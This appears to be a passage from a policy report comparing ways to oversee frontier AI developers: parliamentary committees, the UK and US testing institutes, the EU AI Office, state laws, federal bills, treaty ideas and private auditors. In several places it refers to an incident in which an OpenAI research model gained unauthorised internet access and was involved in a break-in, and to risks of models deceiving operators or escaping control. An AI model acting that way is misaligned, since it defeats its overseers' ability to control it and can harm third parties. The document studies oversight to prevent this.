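The ISC's record is mixed. In 2007 it reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of terrorist suspects between countries. After returning to the subject with better access, it reported in 2018 that British personnel had continued to supply questions or intelligence in 232 cases after they knew or suspected that foreign partners were mistreating a detainee. Even then, it ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. Secret access can therefore expose what public hearings would miss, but a committee that has seen only part of the record can give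 false reassurance.

When the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can publish its reports depends on ministers and elections. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019. The government did not clear it for publication before the December election, which dissolved the committee. A new committee published it in July 2020.

In 2014 the committee touched on the problem of foreign technology companies when it examined the murder of Lee Rigby, a British soldier killed by two men in London. It found that one of the killers had written in an online exchange, five months before the murder, about wanting to kill a soldier. The American company that ran the service had not passed the exchange on, and the agencies learned of it only after the murder. The committee reported that American companies did not regard themselves as bound by British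 warrants, but it had no power to change this.

The ISC is only an analogy for AI, since its statute gives it no authority over developers. A similar committee could see AISI's confidential results and learn what Narayan would not tell the Commons, such as which companies had withheld a model. But AISI holds only what companies choose to give it, so a secret committee that relied on AISI would have the same gaps in its knowledge. The ISC does not face this limit with MI5, because MI5 belongs to the state and Parliament can require it to open its files. To fill the gaps, Parliament would need to give either AISI or the committee a legal right to the developers' own records.

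At least one MP has tried to extend the ISC's remit to a foreign organisation operating in Britain. The *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill*, proposed by the Liberal Democrat Calum Miller, would have given the committee oversight of American military and security operations from British bases. It would also have required others to give the committee information, with exemptions, and a similar bill for AI developers would need the same kind of duty.

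### The dispute over a committee for AI in Congress

In the United States, the debate is over who in Congress should be in charge of AI. Several Democrats want a select committee, which is a special panel within one chamber, or a joint committee with members from both. Senator Ruben Gallego called for a Senate select committee on 9 September 2026, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did so on 24 September, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Luján argued in a letter that AI affects national security, biotechnology, energy, finance and other fields that different committees handle. He wrote that task forces and working groups had helped members learn but could not build up expertise or sustain oversight, and he warned that AI is outpacing Congress's "committee structures, and technical capacity". His evidence included tests by Britain's AISI.

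The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027 and made the proposal a bargaining point. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to propose a select committee, and withheld his endorsement. Van Hollen backed the idea of a joint committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports a cooler response from senators who chair committees or soon will. Ron Wyden, due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

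Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. In November some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schumer won the Senate leadership on 1 December and has not said where he stands. Members of both parties in the House have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and brief Congress. The caucus is voluntary and has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies and agencies choose to tell it.

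The chairs' resistance is partly about status and partly practical. Existing committees already have staff, subpoena power and authority over the agencies that would enforce a new law. A select committee has the powers its founding resolution gives it, and Luján's letter did not specify the proposed committee's membership or jurisdiction. If the committee could only hold hearings and make recommendations, it would put little additional pressure on developers.

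Chairs also have considerable control over who takes part in an inquiry. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who blamed its chairman, Rick Crawford, for excluding the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. Himes said that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it well placed to ask how chips had reached China, and that the exclusion might delay getting to the truth. An inquiry into a frontier developer could likewise hear witnesses without the members who know most about a threat.

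### Publicity, party and continuity

Publicity is the best reason to involve a legislature. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out parts of a letter in which AISI told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He asked AISI to publish the letter the same day, according to 10 Downing Street. Voters therefore know what the government's specialists think. But Burnham chose when to reveal the letter and which passages to read, and MPs did not have to force him to disclose it.

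In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Schumer held in 2023 with technology executives and others. The Senate never released a full record, and the report that followed contained little about safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped to defeat later AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the need for them. That is hard to show, since Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and plenty of bills fail after public hearings. The lack of a record is the stronger complaint, because nobody can now check what the executives told senators. Some subjects still require closed sessions, such as the details of a working cyberattack or a route to a biological weapon. A committee could hear testimony on those in private and still publish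 who testified and what it concluded.

Party interests affect which legislators question AI developers. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*, an opinion article from December 2025, says the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, refused to reconvene a bipartisan House task force on AI. Democrats then set up their own panel and drew criticism over its members' ties to the industry. One member, Josh Gottheimer, is a former Microsoft executive who owned millions of dollars in Microsoft stock, though he said an independent manager controlled it.

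Elections can also interrupt an inquiry. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that a subcommittee he chairs was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In January the chair passes to a Democrat, who may not continue the investigation. The subject could well survive, since Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had also written to OpenAI about the break-in, but the new chair would decide which documents to pursue. Lawmaking is even slower. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Congress's difficulty in catching up with the technology.

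Legislatures are most limited by their lack of access between crises. Onwurah's letter and Hawley's investigation both came more than six weeks after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in. No legislator knew to ask about the warnings of May and June. A committee that meets every few weeks will not find such warnings by itself, however strong its powers. It could instead require a permanent overseer to report to it at fixed intervals on which developers refused access, which tests ran out of time and which alerts remain unexplained. The committee could then call the developer's executives when the answers are poor.

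## Oversight by government institutes and regulators

A government body could be that permanent overseer. Britain and the United States each have a testing institute, but neither can make a developer do anything. The European Union has a regulator with legal powers over the same companies, and several American states have passed laws of their own. Some proposals go much further. One American bill would require government approval before a release, and one British draft would punish the development of superintelligence with up to life in prison.

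### Testing by agreement

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, try to get around the models' safeguards, and study how people might lose control of a model. They usually work in the days or weeks before a release, once the developer has given them access. AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model, a document or an interview. Its staff tell the company what they found, suggest fixes and brief ministers.

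In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". Under that approach, a financial regulator oversees a bank's use of AI, and a medical regulator oversees a diagnostic tool. Neither would have had reason to examine the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody outside OpenAI used it.

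CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security threats. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws. Meta was not on that list. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

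A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can decline the next test. Most developers have reasons to keep cooperating, since the institutes test for free and know things about weapons and state hackers that private testers don't. But a developer has the least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result, which is when testing is most important.

### The American executive order of June 2026

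In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. The White House briefly considered compulsory review of such models, but on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process instead.

Under the order, according to the legal news site Mondaq, a developer submits a model and government agencies measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. The final text rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

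Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that independent testers say they often need. The government would also see a model earlier than most outside testers do, since the period comes before even a limited release. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens, or that deceived its operators, could pass through without anyone testing it for those risks.

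Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to pass it and attackers from learning from its contents. But nobody outside government can tell whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to every company. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get a commercially valuable head start.

The process has been less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, CSIS reports. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was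 describing the administration's current approach as approval before release in all but name.

That gives the government real influence over releases, but the influence is hard to check. A company that fears an export ban will probably hand over its model. But no published rule defines what would satisfy the government, and there is no formal decision under the order that the company could challenge in court.

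### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

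The Office can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. If it still has doubts, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. The Office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

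After that, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access, supplies misleading information or ignores such a demand up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No British or American testing institute has comparable powers.

Four months after these powers took effect, there is no readily found public record of the Office imposing a fine or compelling an evaluation. It may still have acted in private, through requests for information or structured dialogues. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

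The Office's powers are best suited to released models. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper found that the Office receives a detailed report on a model only when the company markets it. OpenAI could therefore have argued in July that its research prototype was outside the Office's authority.

CSIS notes that the Act does not require outside evaluations. But the accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators. A company is exempt from this if it can show that its new model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can propose its own way of doing so.

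### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws, in California and New York, rely on disclosure, and neither creates a body that tests models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, developers send the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, assigns oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

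Of the main laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. New York legislators included an audit requirement in their first version but dropped it after fierce opposition. California legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. According to CSIS, the New York and California laws leave outside assessment optional and only require developers to disclose whether they used it. A pending Michigan bill would require outside assessment.

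These laws also use narrow definitions. The American state bills that CSIS compared all count a risk as catastrophic only at very high levels of harm, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so this clause probably would not have required OpenAI to report it to California.

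California's law now extends beyond SB 53, however. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that bills on AI audits were before the legislature in September 2026. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that the state enacted a string of AI safety laws that autumn and that its attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. Anyone designing an overseer for California should therefore check the new statutes before relying on comparisons from the first half of 2026.

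Newsom has since recommended much stronger rules. Independent evaluators would continuously oversee every major AI company, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations.

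Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks California can act faster than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree, while a federal law would have to survive a presidential veto. Developers also can't quickly move all their researchers out of the state. Both points seem right, but the courts could block the rules, as Wiblin accepts, and a state has no access to the NSA's classified tests.

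### Proposals for a British regulator

The two parliamentary committees that called for a British regulator in the autumn of 2026 wanted to address different problems. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed sorting AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would face few requirements, those with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval, and the law would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and some kinds of profiling. The duties would cover everyone from the company that designs a system to the organisation that uses it.

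A regulator with that remit would deal with thousands of systems in policing, recruitment, welfare and elsewhere. Checking a handful of frontier developers would be a small and very different part of its work. Because it would spend most of its time on automated decisions about individuals, it might never acquire the skills to examine a frontier model.

The business committee's November proposal is closer to the oversight needed after the July incidents. According to SCL, the proposed regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

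The power to pause testing is unusual because almost every other scheme focuses on release. The committee's call for compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses is just as important, because a British regulator would have needed to know about the compromised software service to pause OpenAI's testing in July. If developers decided what counts as material, the rule on material changes would have the same weakness that Kwon and Casper found in existing laws.

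### ControlAI's bill

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a complete draft law by ControlAI, a British campaign group, and has no named parliamentary sponsor. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

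The draft also restricts what might lead to a superintelligence, since it would be too late to act once one appeared. The home secretary would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour in training. The draft bans automating AI research outright. Large suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers, which the home secretary could inspect.

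Inspectors could enter a developer's premises, copy records, demand explanations and operate any AI system they found there. They could also forbid the company from watching or recording their tests, and the company could not keep the test design or the detailed results. That would stop a developer from training its next model on the government's questions. But the home secretary could disclose only general conclusions, so a company might learn that its model had failed without learning enough to fix it. AISI's present arrangement, in which testers suggest fixes, is more useful to an honest developer.

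Applied to existing companies, the draft would do far more than oversee testing. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and under the draft a material improvement in a precursor skill creates a presumption of substantial risk. A court would have to decide whether the company had been reckless. The offences apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, so Google DeepMind's London laboratories would be much more exposed than OpenAI's in San Francisco. A British ban could therefore move research abroad without stopping it. The drafters seem to recognise this, since they would also oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide treaty.

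The text also needs more work. Its clause on fines for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection. A suspension notice, which can halt a company's activity, has no maximum length and no route of appeal, so a company would have to seek judicial review to challenge it. Emergency directions have better limits, since they last up to six months and the home secretary must give Parliament reasons before renewing one.

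### Proposals in Washington

Members of Congress, their negotiators and one developer have produced many federal proposals since July 2026. The proposals differ most in who would do the checking and when. The terms below come from Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and Hashim and colleagues.

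| Proposal | Who would check | When | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' plan | Commerce Department auditors | When the commerce secretary sends them | Under discussion in September | Reuters |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Regularly | Private draft | Baker Botts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, from companies' reports | Within 15 days of an incident | Introduced in July | Broadband Breakfast |
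| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before first release and after substantial changes, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Introduced in November | MeriTalk |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Mostly from 18 months after the start of the law | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Before release, which needs its approval | Announced on 3 December | Hashim and colleagues |

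Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face break-in, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Either provision would probably have left the break-in outside the bill's scope.

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA the model, its safety tests and its deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that a shortage of testers would let models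 through unexamined. A developer could make this more likely by submitting a model at a busy time.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only when officials can foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold and a single agency. But registered evaluators would have to report any such imminent danger within 72 hours, giving the government information it now receives only if the developer chooses to share it.

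Three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, are behind the SAFE AI Act. Maloy's support matters because she is a Republican and the bill would need votes from both parties to survive a veto. Their outline of 19 November promised compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A later discussion draft would embed government evaluators in companies, where they would have continuing access to systems and staff. An embedded evaluator could have noticed the unauthorised internet access in May, weeks before any model was ready for a formal review.

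The SAFE AI Act's delay in taking effect is a serious drawback. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of it would start around the end of 2028. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write rules, but some duties need very little preparation. Developers could begin reporting incidents and keeping logs within weeks of a law passing, while the government recruited people to place inside the companies.

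Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing system for advanced models. Under most of the other schemes, the government must find a reason to intervene, whereas under licensing the applicant must satisfy the regulator first. That suits AI because tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. But a licence for release does not by itself cover what a company does with a model before release.

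In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier described truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. Combining the two ideas would let a regulator follow a model over time as well as make a decision at the end.

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None is likely to pass soon. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

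### Whether governments should do the testing

A government tester doesn't need a developer's repeat business, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) makes part of this case in a letter to the Senate, joined by organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They want the government to set binding standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". They also want compulsory independent audits, and they want models examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The letter leaves room for private auditors, so its support for the government setting standards is clearer than its support for the government running every test.

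The need for secrecy is a better argument for government testers. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require information that a government won't share with a contractor. Private testers could obtain clearances, as defence companies do, but the government would then decide who could compete for the work.

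The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a proposed framework that relies on private assessors. It adds that any requirement to pass a CAISI review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests because the necessary tests don't exist yet. It proposes licensing private verifiers to draw talent and investment into measurement. The premise is largely right, since nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. But somebody has to pay for the research no matter who carries out the assessments, and AISI already combines research with testing.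 The argument supports more funding for testing science but doesn't establish who should apply the results.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. According to AP, Trump regards the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. That gives his administration a reason to avoid alarming findings about American companies. The conflict is stronger for CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

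CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows the difficulty. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models. It found that agents built on one of them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions, a useful result that others could check. It also scored how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may be sound, but readers still have reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published equally damaging results about an American model.

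A government that can delay a release could use that power to punish critics or favour friends. The export restrictions of June 2026 may have had good security reasons, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can be sure. Published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk of abuse. Senate negotiators have discussed involving federal courts in decisions to block a model and letting companies challenge those decisions. Such protections take time, so a law would need to let the government stop an immediate danger first and go through these procedures afterwards.

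Writing the rules delays government oversight more than conducting the reviews does. Critics often complain that oversight is slow, but the American proposals for reviews of 30 or 60 days are weak evidence of this, because today's testers mainly complain that developers give them too little time. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission had to wait two years before it could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A regulator would need authority to update its tests and thresholds without new legislation each time.

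The institutes lack a secure legal basis. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so each administration can rename, redirect or close it. A later president could also revoke the June order. AISI has no statutory basis either. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year.

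Establishing an overseer by statute makes it harder to abolish but doesn't ensure that the government will use it. The European Commission cannot on its own change the EU law that gives the AI Office its powers, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. Ministers can also weaken a regulator by leaving posts empty or never asking it to investigate. Requiring the regulator to publish which models it did and did not examine would at least make such neglect visible.

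### Proposals for an international body

National overseers can't easily oversee developers abroad, and each government worries that strict rules will help its rivals. Several proposals would therefore add international oversight. The mildest would connect existing bodies. AISI and CAISI belong to a network of national institutes that has run joint testing exercises since 2024, but the network has no authority over companies.

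Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that the United States agree on common safety standards with its allies. She also wants a secure line to China for AI incidents that threaten either country, modelled on the Cold War hotline with Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Governments could set up a hotline quickly because it needs no inspectors or shared secrets, but it would carry only what each side knew and chose to disclose. The American government could not have used it to pass on the warnings of May and June 2026, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen them.

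The British business committee wants ministers to publish objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, within three months. It wants the objectives to cover access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and to include an assessment of options for a treaty. The committee says negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards.

ControlAI's draft has the most detailed plan. The home secretary would have to hold a ministerial meeting each half-year and seek a treaty that bans superintelligence, restricts its precursors and provides for verification and inspection. The treaty should also include measures to induce other countries to join.

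In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect the most capable AI systems. The IAEA's history shows that such an authority would be weakest in the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors check all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. The United States and China are both among those five and have long experience of keeping inspectors out of sensitive sites.

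Even countries that accept a right of inspection may hesitate to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another (ControlAI's draft uses the same term), but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments fear a political confrontation and fear that rivals will demand an inspection in return.

An international body would probably find it easier to count chips than to test models. The NSA won't share its classified hacking benchmark with Chinese inspectors, and neither the US nor China will readily give the other's nationals access to its best models. Large data centres are visible, use a lot of electricity and contain chips from very few manufacturers. Inspectors could check how much computing power a country had and whether a declared site was running, without seeing a model's weights. They would still need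 national overseers to cooperate to learn what the computers were doing.

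## Private overseers: contracted auditors, licensed verifiers and an industry-funded body

Governments can also leave the checking to private bodies. Developers can hire an outside auditor to keep a promise, a law can require them to hire a government-licensed one, or the industry can fund a body with power over its members. All three options have serious backers in Washington. The companies that signed the AI Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, two of the bills described above rely on licensed verifiers, and the head of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

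### Auditors hired under the AI Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page Accord on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't get into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

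Under the Accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor could answer yes without asking whether the company's intentions were sound. OpenAI, for example, intended to run its July hacking tests without the usual blocking systems. But the Accord does cover training, so an auditor could have examined the research model behind the break-in.

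Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers sends them to the government or the public. The Accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

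On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a timetable, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

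The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. They could spend January helping to write the standards, but would then be checking their own work. A company that writes its standards alone has an incentive to describe what it already does.

Speed is the best argument for the Accord. The companies will hire auditors three months after signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. A contract is also easier to change than a statute when auditors need a new kind of test.

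A company can abandon a voluntary promise just as quickly. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. The Accord partly addresses this problem because six companies made the same promise together, so none should lose customers by keeping it. Breaking a public promise can also count as deception under American consumer law. But the Accord's wording is so loose that a company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly evaluator to check very little, and its competitors might never find out.

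### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Licensing is a way to keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators. The idea goes back to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government sets a required result, such as a sufficiently low chance of a catastrophe, and licenses private firms to secure it. Every developer has to hire one of these firms. The firms compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any firm that does the job badly.

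Private oversight is attractive when few officials understand the technology. A private firm can pay engineers the market rate and change its tests without waiting for a legislature, while the government only has to judge the results. But Thomas argues that to know whether an auditor's findings were valid, the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests, which would duplicate the auditor's work. They could re-test only a sample, as tax inspectors do, but they would still have to be capable of testing a frontier model.

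In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version called private governance. Companies that joined a private body certified by the government would gain protection from some lawsuits. If the body lost its certificate because of one member's safety lapse, every member would lose that protection, so companies would have a reason to join a strict body. Thomas objects that the scheme allows bodies with few members, whose members would face little pressure from peers. Any body for frontier developers would have this weakness, because there are so few frontier developers.

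Fathom, a nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, has promoted licensed verifiers to policymakers across the United States. A California bill, SB 813, would have a state commission license "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which could grant liability benefits to companies that chose to use them. The bill was still pending in April 2026. By June, two members of Congress had drafted a compulsory version of the scheme.

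### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have had CAISI license the verifiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Audits would have taken place twice a year, and the verifiers would have been shielded from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

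On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which gave the licensing job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The June draft defined a frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so it would not have covered a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The July bill closed that gap by setting no minimum revenue for its basic duties.

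The table shows the tiers in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years, and developers in higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers.

| Developer | Threshold | Check or report | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The company publishes its own report on each model and reports serious incidents to Commerce | At release, and within 72 hours of learning of an incident |
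| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An outside auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether the company follows its own safety framework | Every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed verifier assesses whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

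Only the verifier has to decide whether a company's promises are good enough. Its assessment covers models used inside the company as well as released ones. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

That is an odd question for a private firm to decide, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. The firm would also probably rely on its client for the estimate of benefits. The Under Secretary could narrow the question through regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments.

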